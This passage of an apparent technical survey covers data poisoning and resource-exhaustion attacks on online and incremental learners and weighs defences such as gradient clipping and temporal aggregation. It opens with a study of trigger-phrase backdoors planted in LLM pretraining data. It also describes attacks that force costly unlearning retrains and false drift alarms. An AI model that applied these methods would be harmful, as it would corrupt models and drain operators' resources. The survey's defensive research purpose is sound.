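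In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied whether poisoning persists in much larger models. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered hostile documents through the training data, each with some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model learned this even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the hostile documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

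Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, but they mainly studied pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and their poisoned models fail only when a trigger is present. The service therefore remains usable for most people. The study provides little evidence about whether 250 documents could ruin a model's general performance through later updates.

Souly and colleagues measured how further clean training affected a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They poisoned a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, until the trigger worked almost every time. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. In one of three cases, the success rate fell faster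 than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With so few cases, they draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

The number of hostile documents mattered in these experiments, whereas the running mean depends on the share of documents that are hostile. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to correct the model's response to the trigger. General degradation should fade faster if the later data are clean and cover the same tasks, because much of that data then contradicts what the model learned from the attack.

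### Defences for stored examples

Zhong and colleagues tested a screening method called activation clustering. After each task, it sorts the training examples by the class the model assigns them, then splits each class into two groups by the activity in one of the network's last layers. A clean split suggests the model may be recognising the two groups for different reasons, for instance because the examples in one group carry a trigger. The defender then corrects the labels in the suspicious group and trains the model on those examples again.

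In one test, the attacker added a trigger to 3,000 images and labelled them all as the same digit. The method flagged 2,896 of them (96.5%) and wrongly flagged 125 clean images. The test used one learner on simple digit images, and the method compared the size of the suspicious group with the expected amount of poison, which a real defender would not know. The method is also poorly suited to the attack by Ariffin and colleagues, which makes every label in the buffer false and so leaves no correctly labelled group to compare with.

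Balancing the buffer does not solve that problem either. Ariffin and colleagues' buffer reserved space for every class, including normal traffic, but the detector still collapsed. Balancing controls how many examples of each class the buffer holds, and false labels can leave those counts almost unchanged.

They recommend protecting the buffer against tampering, checking its contents for anomalies and periodically verifying stored labels, but did not test these measures. A digital signature on each example and its label would reveal a change made in storage, but not a label that was already wrong when the system signed it, so the operator would still need to check some labels against a trusted source.

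Abbasi and colleagues tested EWC on CIFAR-100 with a stronger weight penalty, the obvious defence for learners without a buffer. Raising the penalty's strength, λ, reduced forgetting only slightly and substantially lowered the model's overall accuracy. A penalty weak enough to let the model learn a new task also lets poisoned data change its weights.

Separating the tasks inside the network may work better. Zhong and colleagues found that a method that assigns each task a largely separate set of neurons limited the spread of a backdoor between tasks much more than the other methods they tested. But the method requires information about which task each input belongs to, and a service that receives unlabelled traffic from many sources often lacks this information.

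## Exhausting the compute, memory and labels that updates need

An exhaustion attack makes updates cost more than the operator can afford. Many incremental learners are cheap to run only because they rarely retrain from scratch. Suppose a cheap update costs 1 unit of computing and a full retrain costs 1,000. If the learner retrains once every n updates, the average cost per update is

1 + 1,000/n

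Suppose an incremental update takes 1 unit of compute and a retrain takes 1,000. The average per update is then 2 units if the learner retrains every 1,000 updates and 101 if it retrains every 10. With 10 units available per update, the learner can retrain about once every 111 updates, and it falls behind if it retrains more often. At one retrain every 10 updates, each group of ten needs 1,010 units and gets 100, so the backlog grows by 910 units per group.

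An attacker may need to control only a small share of the traffic. If every hostile record triggers a retrain and nothing else does, the budget runs out once hostile records make up 0.9% of updates.

### Deletion requests that force a retrain

The best-tested attack of this kind works through deletion. Privacy laws in Europe and California let people ask an organisation to erase their data, and the organisation may also have to remove the data's influence on its models. Retraining without the data does this exactly, but slowly. Faster methods, called machine unlearning, adjust the existing model, so each deletion becomes an incremental update. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) showed how an attacker can make these updates take more computation.

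Marchant and colleagues attacked certified removal, a method that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2020. It guarantees that the model after a deletion is statistically hard to distinguish from one retrained without the deleted record. For any set of possible models, the probability that the updated model is in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model is, plus a small δ, and vice versa. Marchant and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001.

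To make this possible, the learner adds a random term to its loss during training, with a standard deviation of σ. The resulting randomness in the parameters can hide small errors later. When someone asks for a deletion, the learner estimates how the parameters would have differed without the record and changes them by

Δθ = H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the deleted record, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The estimate is slightly wrong, and the errors add up over many deletions. After a perfect retrain, the gradient of the training loss on the remaining data would be zero, so the learner keeps an upper limit β on how far the gradient is from zero. Each deletion raises this limit:

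β ← β + γ ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖

X contains the features of the remaining records, and γ is a constant that depends on the loss. Once β exceeds a threshold, the random term can no longer hide the error, so the learner retrains and resets β to zero. The threshold is

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

which is about 2.3 when σ is 10.

Because Δθ appears twice in the update to β, a record that shifts the parameters four times as far uses up sixteen times as much of the allowance. The attacker creates such records by adjusting the features of ordinary ones, within a limit, to make Δθ longer, while keeping their labels the same. The attacker submits the records as training data, perhaps through several fake accounts, and later requests their deletion one at a time.

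Marchant and colleagues tested this on logistic regression models for MNIST digits, a smaller set of only 3s and 8s, clothing images, and sensor readings from people doing six activities. The attacker knew the other users' data and the model, apart from the random term, and could change each image by at most 5% of the largest possible total change. The last two columns of the table apply the cost formula above to the long-run results. A retrain cost of 1,000 matches the speed difference that Guo and colleagues reported.

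| Dataset | Deletions before first retrain: clean | Poisoned | Share of deletions that force a retrain: clean | Poisoned | Average cost: clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.27% | 4.43% | 13.7 | 45.3 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 132 | 8.15 | 0.66% | 7.69% | 7.6 | 77.9 |
| Clothing | 119 | 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.18% | 8.8 | 22.8 |
| Activity sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 | 2.37% | 9.37% | 24.7 | 94.7 |

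With a budget of 10 units, the models for two digits and for clothing could keep up with deletions of ordinary records but not of poisoned ones. The other two models would exceed it even without an attack. The poisoned records lowered the models' initial accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably miss them.

The long-run figures are for 500 deletions, all poisoned. In the two-digit test, these forced about 38 retrains, compared with about 3 for clean records. A real service would also receive ordinary deletions, and both kinds add to β. If a tenth of the deletions were poisoned, about 1.4% of all deletions would force a retrain, and the average deletion would take about 15 units. The attacker has to keep supplying new records, because the learner can delete each one only once.

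The attack works with less inside knowledge than the attacker had in these tests. When the attacker used similar data in place of the real training set, the first retrain came after 7.88 deletions in the two-digit test and 19.0 on MNIST, almost the same as before. The size of the alterations mattered much more. When they were limited to 0.5% instead of 5%, the two-digit model handled 72 deletions before it retrained.

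An operator can make the model less sensitive to individual records, but this lowers its accuracy. In the two-digit test, making regularisation ten times as strong raised the number of poisoned deletions before the first retrain from 8 to 512 and reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%. The most accurate setting, at 96.8%, retrained on the first poisoned deletion, though it could handle only about six ordinary deletions before retraining.

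Marchant and colleagues discuss other countermeasures without testing them. An operator could filter out unusual records, but small alterations are hard to detect. Rejecting records with a large influence on the model would also exclude some legitimate ones. An unlearning method that never retrains might still need more work to remove poisoned records, and it is unclear whether it could keep its privacy guarantee indefinitely.

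The results apply to linear models trained offline, and in 2022 no comparable guarantee existed for deep networks. Some simpler learners, such as naive Bayes, are immune because they can delete a record exactly, and the time this takes does not depend on the record's contents. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, credits Marchant and colleagues with the first poisoning attack on unlearning efficiency, and another, *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), says the problem needs more study. Other attacks on unlearning, including the one in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), reduce the model's usefulness rather than its speed.

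A simple way to limit retraining is to process deletion requests in batches. Daily batches, for example, cause at most one retrain a day, but the data to be deleted then influence the model for up to a day longer. The law requires erasure "without undue delay", so the operator can't freely extend this period.

### False drift alarms

Many stream learners retrain when a drift detector, which monitors the data or the model's errors, signals a change. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe a common two-level arrangement. After a warning, the learner starts storing recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. After an alarm, it replaces the old classifier with the new one. This arrangement saves computation only if alarms are rare.

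A short burst of errors can trigger an alarm. Suppose a detector raises one when the overall error rate is three standard errors above its earlier level. If the classifier got 10% of the first 1,000 examples wrong, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points and the alarm level is about 12.8%. An attacker can reach that level with 33 consecutive examples that the classifier gets wrong. After 10,000 examples, the attacker needs 102, which is a smaller share of the stream.

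One false alarm may also lead to another. If the new classifier has learned mainly from the attacker's examples, it will make mistakes on ordinary data when the attack stops, and the detector will report a second change.

Korycki and Krawczyk argue that unnecessary retraining could slow a system down or even paralyse it while it recovers. In their view, scattered hostile examples will not raise a false drift alarm, but a group that looks like a coherent new pattern can. Creating such a group requires considerable knowledge of the real data. Detectors may be vulnerable because, according to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), most assume that drift is unrelated to the classifier in use, while an attacker can study that classifier and respond to it.

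Some later attacks on drift detectors aim to avoid alarms rather than trigger them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, construct streams with real drift that common detectors miss. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tests ways to get malicious programs past a detector and finds that adding more poisoned samples can make the attack less successful. These results show that attackers can manipulate detectors, but neither paper measures how much computing a series of false alarms would use.

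Protecting a model against one attack can increase the time the system spends on each false alarm. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), adapting a malware detector to a new period of data took an average of 0.24 hours, or 0.76 hours when the detector was also trained to resist altered malware. Most of the 0.76 hours went to generating the altered programs on 30 parallel workers. Running adaptations one after another, the system could complete 100 a day without this training but only 31 with it.

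The operator can set a minimum interval between retrains. In the cost model, a minimum of 112 updates keeps the average within the budget however many alarms the attacker causes. But if a real change comes just after a retrain, the learner has to wait to retrain again. Suppose the minimum is a week, the service handles 10,000 inputs a week, and the change lowers accuracy from 95% to 70%. The wait could then cause up to 2,500 extra errors. An attacker who expects a change could trigger a false alarm just before it to maximize the wait.

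*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studies a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The detector retrained on its own labels, and retraining it less often made real drift harder to follow. Weekly retraining could take a lot of compute, so the paper also tests retraining only on the inputs the detector was least certain about. This reduces the compute each retrain needs, but an attacker could then gain a larger share of the training data by sending inputs the detector is unsure about.

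### Models that grow with the stream

Some incremental learners store more as they learn. Korycki and Krawczyk note that online learners need a way to forget, or their complexity can grow without limit. An attacker could try to speed up this growth, and the damage would depend on what makes the model grow. The estimates below are derived from the learners' update rules, not from measured attacks.

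A kernel classifier compares each input with stored examples, called support vectors, and adds up the weighted results:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

K measures the similarity between two inputs, and αᵢ is the weight of stored example i. In a simple online version, the learner stores every example it gets wrong. If it starts with 1,000 stored examples and an attacker causes 9,000 mistakes, each later prediction needs 10,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Processing the inputs that cause those mistakes takes about 50 million comparisons, compared with 9 million if the model had not grown.

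A prototype learner stores typical examples and adds a new one when an input is far enough from all the others. The range of valid inputs limits the number of prototypes, but with many features this limit is too high to protect the learner's memory. Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1 and a new prototype must be at least 0.5 away from every stored one. An attacker can then send points whose features are all 0, 0.5 or 1, of which there are 59,049 with 10 features and about 3.5 billion with 20.

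Decision trees for data streams can be much harder to inflate. A Hoeffding tree in its basic form adds a branch only if the best way to split a group of examples beats the second best by at least

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

on a scale from 0 to 1. Here n is the number of examples in the group and δ is the accepted probability of choosing the wrong split. With δ at one in ten million and an advantage of 0.1, the tree needs 806 examples for each split. An attacker who sent 10,000 examples could therefore cause about 12 splits of this kind, although a learner that combines many trees would grow in all of them.

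An attacker who can keep the two-level drift detector at the warning level without causing an alarm can also use up memory, because the learner continues to store examples and train its background classifier. Limiting the size of the warning buffer prevents this, but if a genuine change is slow, the learner may then have too few examples of the new pattern when the alarm comes.

A fixed memory limit stops the growth in all these learners, but the operator has to decide what happens when the memory is full. If the learner discards its oldest entries, 1,000 hostile examples can replace everything in a store of 1,000, so the attack degrades the model instead of exhausting its memory. If it refuses new entries, it keeps what it has learned but can't adapt to real drift. Discarding entries that closely resemble others preserves variety, but it also favours an attacker who sends widely spaced points.

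### Using up the labelling budget

Human labels are often the scarcest resource. In active learning, the model selects which inputs a person should label, usually those it is least certain about. This makes good use of a small labelling budget, but an attacker can waste that budget by sending inputs likely to make the model uncertain. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that even if the labeller recognises a hostile input and labels it correctly, the operator has still spent time and money on it.

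In an experiment in *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review with a study of active learning, the attacker diverted labeling by placing samples close to the boundary between two classes, where the classifier was least certain. In the first trial, the learner chose the attacker's samples in every round, and these also distorted the boundary even though their labels were correct. In ten further trials, the attack lowered accuracy for the first 15 labels.

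Choosing inputs at random resisted the attack but produced a less accurate classifier than a mixture of methods. A rule that favoured inputs unlike the attacker's also held up well at first, but it chose too many examples from one class. A later review, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), describes the mixed approach as a way to make the learner pick hostile samples less often. Both works measure the attack mainly by its effect on accuracy, but the learner chose hostile samples in every round, which is direct evidence that an attacker can take over a labelling budget.

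More recent work suggests that the inputs need not look suspicious. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) made imperceptible changes to inputs to make the model uncertain about them and so select them for labelling, testing three datasets and three selection rules. They aimed to plant a backdoor, which may need only a few selected inputs, whereas an attacker who wants to exhaust the labelling budget must keep supplying most of the inputs selected.

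Suppose an operator can label 100 of the 10,000 inputs that arrive each day and chooses the ones the model is least certain about. An attacker can take every label by sending 200 inputs, only 2% of the traffic, that the model is less certain about than all the others. If the operator assigns half the labels at random, about 49 will go to legitimate inputs. However, random assignment leaves fewer labels for new kinds of input when the data really change. If a new kind of input makes up 1% of the traffic and there is no attack, choosing by uncertainty could give it all 100 labels, but it would receive only about 50 if half were assigned at random.

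Limiting the number of labels per contributor would also help. With a limit of five a day, the attacker would need 20 accounts to use the whole budget. But a genuine change that first appears in one customer's data would get at most five labels a day until it spread to other customers.

An operator might avoid the cost of human labelling by letting the model label its own data. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that this could keep its detector up to date with no human labels, which the researchers attribute to slow drift in the jailbreaks they studied. Self-labelling removes the labelling budget as a target but exposes the learner to the attacks on self-training described earlier.

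### Data that take longer to learn

Much of the research on energy and delay concerns the energy and time that predictions take. In one demonstration, Shumailov and colleagues made Microsoft's online translator take 6,000 times as long to respond. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and lists six attacks that take place during training, five of which produce a model that uses more energy when it makes predictions.

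*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes an attack that trains a network to produce fewer zeros internally. This increases energy use on processors that save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros. The attacker must control the training, because the attack changes the training objective for some of the examples. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Huang extended the attack to processors in mobile devices, where it also increases the energy used for predictions.

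The sixth attack increases the compute that training itself uses. In *Stealthy Energy Consumption-oriented Attacks on Training Stage in Deep Learning*, Chen and Li (2023) altered images slightly so that a substitute model still classified them correctly but gave the wrong classes almost as much probability as the right one. They expected a network to need more passes over the data to learn from such images. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with altered images making up 2%, 10% or 18% of the training data.

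Their headline result, an 88% increase in the number of passes, comes from one network on CIFAR-10, with 18% of the images altered and training stopped at 89% accuracy. For the same network and data, stopping at other accuracies from 86% to 93% gave changes ranging from a 6% decrease to a 69% increase. The average increase over all eight stopping points was about 41%. When training instead stopped after a long period without improvement, the increase was between 18% and 35% for the three networks tested. Accuracy generally fell by less than one point.

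One result on SVHN was far larger, with the network needing 974% more passes to reach 94% accuracy. Its best accuracy on clean data was only 94.36%, so a tiny drop in accuracy could greatly delay reaching the target. The increase was 39% when the attack altered 10% of the images instead of 18%. These figures suggest that setting a target close to the model's best performance is risky even without an attacker, and that it is hard to predict how much an attack will slow training.

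Chen and Li trained each network from scratch, so their results apply most directly to operators who retrain periodically. Hostile data can't add training passes to a learner that takes only one gradient step per example. If an incremental learner trains on each new batch until it reaches a target, the operator can cap the number of passes. This limits the compute that hostile data can use, but a genuine change in the data may also produce examples that are hard to learn, and training will then stop before the model has learned them properly.

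Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found that defences against attacks on accuracy did not work against energy attacks. They identify only one defence proposed against energy attacks, an input filter that counters a single kind of attack on predictions. They add that any defence must use less energy than the attack would waste. A fixed cap easily meets this condition because it requires almost no calculation.

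### Dividing the budget among contributors

A cap on total spending limits the operator's bill, but an attacker can still use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for legitimate updates. The operator can reduce this risk by giving each contributor a share of the allowance. In certified removal, for example, the learner calculates how much each deletion adds to β, so it could count that amount against the share of the account that submitted the record. Once an account had used up its share, the learner could postpone further deletions from it, but only for as long as the law allows.

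Equal shares work well only if accounts are hard to create. If 1,000 accounts share the budget equally, an attacker with 10 of them can use 1% of it, but an attacker who adds 1,000 fake accounts can use about half. New accounts could start with smaller shares, but this would also restrict genuine new customers, who may be the first to send kinds of data the model has not yet learned.

Fixed shares also waste resources when contributors have different needs. If a real change first affects five of the 1,000 accounts, the learner can use only 0.5% of its budget on it, even if the other accounts need no updates. A more flexible rule would serve every account's first request before any account's second, then make the remaining capacity available to all. An attacker could not delay other accounts' first requests by sending more from the same account, but the five affected customers would have to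 compete with the attacker for the remaining capacity.

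## Limiting how far an update can move the model

An operator can reduce the damage from poisoning without knowing which data are hostile, by limiting how much any one example, contributor or period can change the model. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) distinguishes "model enhancement" defences, which change the model or how it trains, from "model-agnostic" ones, which do not. Gradient clipping is a model enhancement, while combining several models is model-agnostic and can therefore sometimes be used with a learner the operator cannot modify.

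### A cap on the running mean

The running-mean learner moves w a twentieth of the way towards each new point x. Suppose it now limits the difference between them to 2 in either direction:

w ← w + 0.05 · clip(x − w, −2, 2)

As before, the clean points are 0 and one point in ten is a hostile 10. With the cap, each hostile point raises w by 0.1, and each clean point lowers it by 5% of its current value. On average, the increases and decreases balance when 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9 × 0.05 × w, so w settles at about 0.22, compared with 1.0 without the cap. If the attacker sent 1,000 instead of 10, w would still settle at about 0.22 with the cap, but would reach 100 without it.

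When the share of hostile points, ε, is below one half, the long-run shift is at most the cap multiplied by ε/(1 − ε). Kloft and Laskov's limit for the centroid detector has the same form, with the detector's radius in place of the cap. When ε is above one half, the cap helps the attacker because it limits how far the clean points can pull w back. With 60% hostile points, w settles at about 8.7 with the cap and 6.0 without it.

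The cap also slows legitimate learning. If there is no attack and the true mean moves from 0 to 10, the uncapped learner reaches 8 in 32 steps. The capped learner can rise by only 0.1 per step, so it takes 80 steps.

| Learning rate | Cap | Long-run shift under attack | Steps to reach 8 after a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 1.00 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.22 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.11 | 160 |
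| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 320 |
| 0.01 | none | 1.00 | 161 |

At a given learning rate, halving the cap halves the damage but doubles the time the learner needs to adapt. Lowering only the learning rate works less well against a long attack, because it slows adaptation without changing where w ends up. It does help against a short attack that stops before w gets there.

An operator can recover some speed by combining a tight cap with a higher learning rate. With a cap of 0.5 and a rate of 0.2, w again reaches 8 in 80 steps and the attack shifts it by only 0.06, though w fluctuates more if the clean values vary. But the cap relies on the assumption that rare, large values are misleading. If the 10s in the example were genuine, the correct mean would be 1.0, and the capped learner would still settle at 0.22.

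### Clipping gradients and changing the loss

For the loss ½(x − w)², the gradient is −(x − w), so capping the difference is a simple form of gradient clipping. Replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss has the same effect. The Huber loss, a standard robust loss, grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones.

In linear regression, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input. The Huber loss, a robust loss, caps the error's contribution to the gradient but not the input's, so an attacker can still cause a huge update by sending a huge input. Clipping the whole gradient prevents this. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) compares the two methods on artificial data with corrupted inputs and labels. The Huber loss did poorly, while clipped learners reached useful estimates.

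Setting the cap is difficult because gradients tend to shrink as a model improves. A cap that suits a trained model slows down an untrained one, as happened in the linear regression tests. Merad and Gaïffas therefore store the lengths of recent gradients and use a chosen quantile of them, such as the median, as the cap. Some of the stored lengths come from hostile gradients, so the quantile must be low enough to exclude those. Merad and Gaïffas suggest a level of at most about 1 − 2η, where η is the share of gradients that are hostile.

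This moving cap gave fast learning and good accuracy in linear regression. Fixed caps suited logistic regression better, because the loss already limits the gradient, but no method came close to the true solution there. In tests with small neural networks and 2% corrupted data, fixed caps slowed learning and sometimes prevented convergence. Clipping also weakened the accumulative attacks described earlier but did not always stop them.

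A moving cap might suit drifting data, since a real change in the data produces larger gradients and so raises the cap. Merad and Gaïffas did not test this, and an attacker could also raise the cap by sending examples with large gradients. If the learner stores 100 gradient lengths and uses their median, 51 consecutive hostile examples are enough to control the cap.

### Batches, contributors and periods

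Many learners average the gradients in a batch before they update, and clipping that average may not limit the influence of a hostile point. Suppose each batch of ten points contains one hostile 10 and nine clean 0s. The average difference from w is 1 − w, which is below the cap of 2, so clipping the average changes nothing and w still settles at 1.0. If the learner instead clips each difference before averaging, w settles at 0.22.

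The learner can also give each contributor equal weight. Suppose one attacker sends 100 points with a value of 10, and 99 honest contributors send a total of 900 points with a value of 0. The plain average is 1.0. If the learner first averages each person's points and then averages the 100 results, it gets 0.1. But an attacker who spread the same 100 points over 100 accounts would raise the result to about 5.0, which is worse than the plain average. Equal weighting also wastes information, because someone who sends a lot of good data counts no more than someone who sends a single point.

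A limit on the size of each input slows an attack but does not necessarily restrict which model the attacker can eventually reach. Wang and colleagues proved this for online logistic regression. Their attacker sends a series of examples, each pointing from the current model towards the model the attacker wants. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If each example closes 5% of the remaining gap, 90 examples close 99% of the original gap and 135 close 99.9%. When the size limit is already small, halving either the limit or the learning rate roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

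This result applies to the semi-online adversary, who can put every hostile example at the end of the stream, where no clean data follow to undo the damage. A capped running mean has the same weakness. Twenty hostile 10s in a row raise w from 0 to 2.0 with the cap and to 6.4 without it. The capped value is still far above the cap's long-run limit of 0.22 for scattered attacks.

Limiting the influence of each period gives some protection from such bursts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes temporal aggregation, which combines the predictions of models trained on different intervals of data. In a simple version, the operator trains a separate model each week and the latest eleven vote. If nine agree on an answer, an attack confined to three weeks cannot change it, because at least six of the eleven votes remain. The paper proves limits of this kind for attacks that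 last a limited time and for attacks that began only recently. The operator can calculate the limit for each prediction from the votes.

This guarantee holds however much of an affected week's data is hostile. However, each model in the example learns from only one week of data, and a genuine change may take six weeks to win a majority. Delaying updates instead takes less computing but gives weaker protection. It leaves time for checks, but if no one makes them, the same hostile data reach the model later.

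### A fast model and a slow model

Collinge and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of fast learning by running two logistic regression classifiers with different learning rates, 0.1 and 0.0001. Both train on the same stream, and the system combines their outputs:

output = λ · (fast model's output) + (1 − λ) · (slow model's output)

Gradient descent also adjusts the weight λ to reduce the loss of the combined output on separate validation data. If the fast model starts doing badly on these data, λ falls and the slow model has more influence.

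In Collinge and colleagues' test on MNIST digits, both models first trained on 10,000 examples. The attacker then supplied 17% of the data and tried to raise the overall error. The system used 200 clean examples to adjust λ between limits of 0.08 and 0.92. During the attack, λ fell from the upper limit to the lower one, and it returned to the upper limit after the fast model recovered. They report that this effectively mitigated the attack. The lower limit lets λ respond more readily when conditions change, but it also leaves the poisoned model with some influence on every answer.

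The slow model withstands attacks mainly because it learns very little. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a running mean would cover about 10% of the distance to a new value in 1,000 steps. The mean would still reach the attacker's value eventually, so the defence is designed for short attacks.

The defence also depends heavily on the validation data, and Collinge and colleagues did not test it with real drift. If conditions change and the 200 clean examples still describe the old conditions, the slow model will look better on them just when the system needs the fast one. Two hundred examples are few enough for people to replace regularly, but someone has to notice when they are out of date. Collinge and colleagues mention using a window of recent training data instead, which would follow drift but could be poisoned by the attacker.

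### Adversarial training

Adversarial training usually prepares a model for altered inputs by adding such inputs, correctly labeled, to its training data. In their study of automated online learning, Nwokoye and colleagues adapted this idea to poisoning. For each incoming batch, which might already be poisoned, they used the same kind of attack to create extra training data, and trained the learner on both. They tested it with the label flips and random noise described earlier, on the same traffic dataset, IoTID20. The noise changed each feature by up to 10% of its range.

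Against label flips, the defence often did more harm than the attack. The table gives accuracy for the five tree-based learners:

| Learner | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, 40% flipped | Adversarial training, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 | 0.429 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
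| Streaming Random Patches | 0.936 | 0.112 | 0.153 | 0.906 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.703 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.942 | 0.123 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

Without an attack, adversarial training ruined three of the learners and more than halved the accuracy of a fourth. With 40% of labels flipped, it improved only Leveraging Bagging, from 0.191 to 0.296, which is still too low to be useful.

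Nwokoye and colleagues emphasise the result for Streaming Random Patches, which reached an accuracy of 0.906 when the attacker flipped every label. A likely explanation is that the defence flipped the labels back. The accuracy figures suggest that the data have two classes, so flipping a wrong label would restore the correct one. The same defence would put false labels on clean data, which would explain why the learner scored only 0.112 with no attack. If this explanation is right, the good result depends on the attacker flipping almost all the labels.

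Adversarial training was less harmful against noise, where the added examples kept their labels. When 40% of examples were noisy, it raised the accuracy of Leveraging Bagging from 0.607 to 0.904. But it reduced the Hoeffding Tree's accuracy on clean data from 0.942 to 0.686. At 40% noise, none of the adversarially trained learners exceeded 0.942, the accuracy of always choosing the more common class.

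ETSI assesses defences by their overhead as well as by accuracy and robustness, but Nwokoye and colleagues do not report how much extra time or memory their defence used. Flipping labels and adding random noise take little computation. However, if the defence adds as many examples as there were originally, the learner has to process twice as many, which could itself be a problem for small connected devices.

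### What the guarantees assume

Tests show how a defence performs against particular attacks, whereas a guarantee covers every attack that meets its assumptions. Most guarantees for online learners assume that the right answer stays fixed, so they do not cover drift.

van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, allow an attacker to corrupt up to k of the T examples in a stream, at any positions and by any amount. They measure regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model, counting only the clean examples. The loss must be convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, as in linear and logistic regression.

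Their learner keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradient lengths it has seen. It skips an update if the gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest on the list. Since at most k of the listed gradients are hostile, at least one is clean. The shortest therefore cannot exceed G, the length of the largest clean gradient, and every gradient the learner uses is at most 2G long. With online gradient descent, the regret is at most

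2DG (√T + 2k + √k + 2)

where D is the greatest distance between any two permitted models. For a stream of 10,000 examples, this gives an average regret per clean example of at most 0.02DG with no corruption, 0.06DG with 100 corrupted examples and 0.47DG with 1,000. The worst possible value is DG, so the guarantee becomes empty once about 19% of the examples are hostile.

The attack doesn't change how fast the average regret falls if the number of hostile examples, k, grows no faster than the square root of the stream's length. That allows on the order of 100 hostile examples in a stream of 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 in a stream of a million, or 0.1%. van Erven and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid extra regret proportional to k. The learner needs an upper limit on k in advance, which few operators could set with confidence.

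If the hostile share of the data stays constant, some error may be permanent. Suppose 10% of the points are +1, 10% are −1 and the rest are 0. The learner can't tell whether the attacker sent the positive points or the negative ones, and more data will not help. Van Erven and colleagues find an exception when the outliers are the most extreme values of a fixed distribution. This assumption suits faulty sensors better than attackers, who can choose less extreme values.

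*LEARN* (2024) modifies the loss instead of discarding updates, again for a learner that does not know which k rounds an adversary has corrupted. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (2025) considers corrupted gradients when the range of permitted models has no fixed limit, so D no longer provides a bound.

The guarantee by Merad and Gaïffas allows a constant hostile share η, but each example must be hostile independently with that probability, which rules out planned bursts. The attacker may adapt the hostile gradients to the current model. The clean examples come from a fixed distribution, and the proof uses the quantile of clean gradients, which an operator can only estimate. In the simplest case, where the noise in clean gradients does not grow as the model moves away from the best one, the main condition is

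(1 − η)² μ > η L

Here L and μ are upper and lower bounds on how sharply the loss curves. If they are equal, as for the running mean, the condition allows a hostile share of up to 38%. If L is 10 times μ, the limit falls to about 8%, and if it is 100 times μ, to about 1%. Even when the hostile share is within the limit, the learner keeps some error. If the noise is assumed only to have finite variance, the bound on this error grows roughly with the square root of the hostile share. For neural networks, the theory shows at most that the model reaches a region where the true gradient is small, which does not ensure good accuracy.

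The certificates from Bose and colleagues cover a stronger attacker, who adapts each hostile point to the learner's whole history. The points still arrive at random and must stay within a permitted region. Each certificate rests on the inequality

long-run average loss ≤ max { E[V(w′)] + loss(w) − V(w) }

The maximum is over every model w and every permitted hostile point, and w′ is the model after the next update. The defender may choose any function V. Over a long run, the V terms from consecutive steps cancel because V(w′) at one step is V(w) at the next, leaving a bound on the average loss.

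Suppose the loss is w² and hostile points must lie between 0 and 10. For the uncapped running mean, choosing V(w) = 10.26w² + 19.49w limits the long-run average loss to 1.23. An attacker who always sends 10 reaches this value, so no certificate can give this learner a tighter limit. With the cap of 2, the same attacker causes a long-run average loss of about 0.06.

Bose and colleagues also added random noise to each update in the 20-dimensional version, and report that noise with a suitable shape greatly reduced the error under attack. This is surprising, because an attacker who keeps sending the same extreme point shifts the average equally far with or without noise, and the noise itself adds error. The noise may have disrupted the particular attacker they tested without protecting against the worst possible one.

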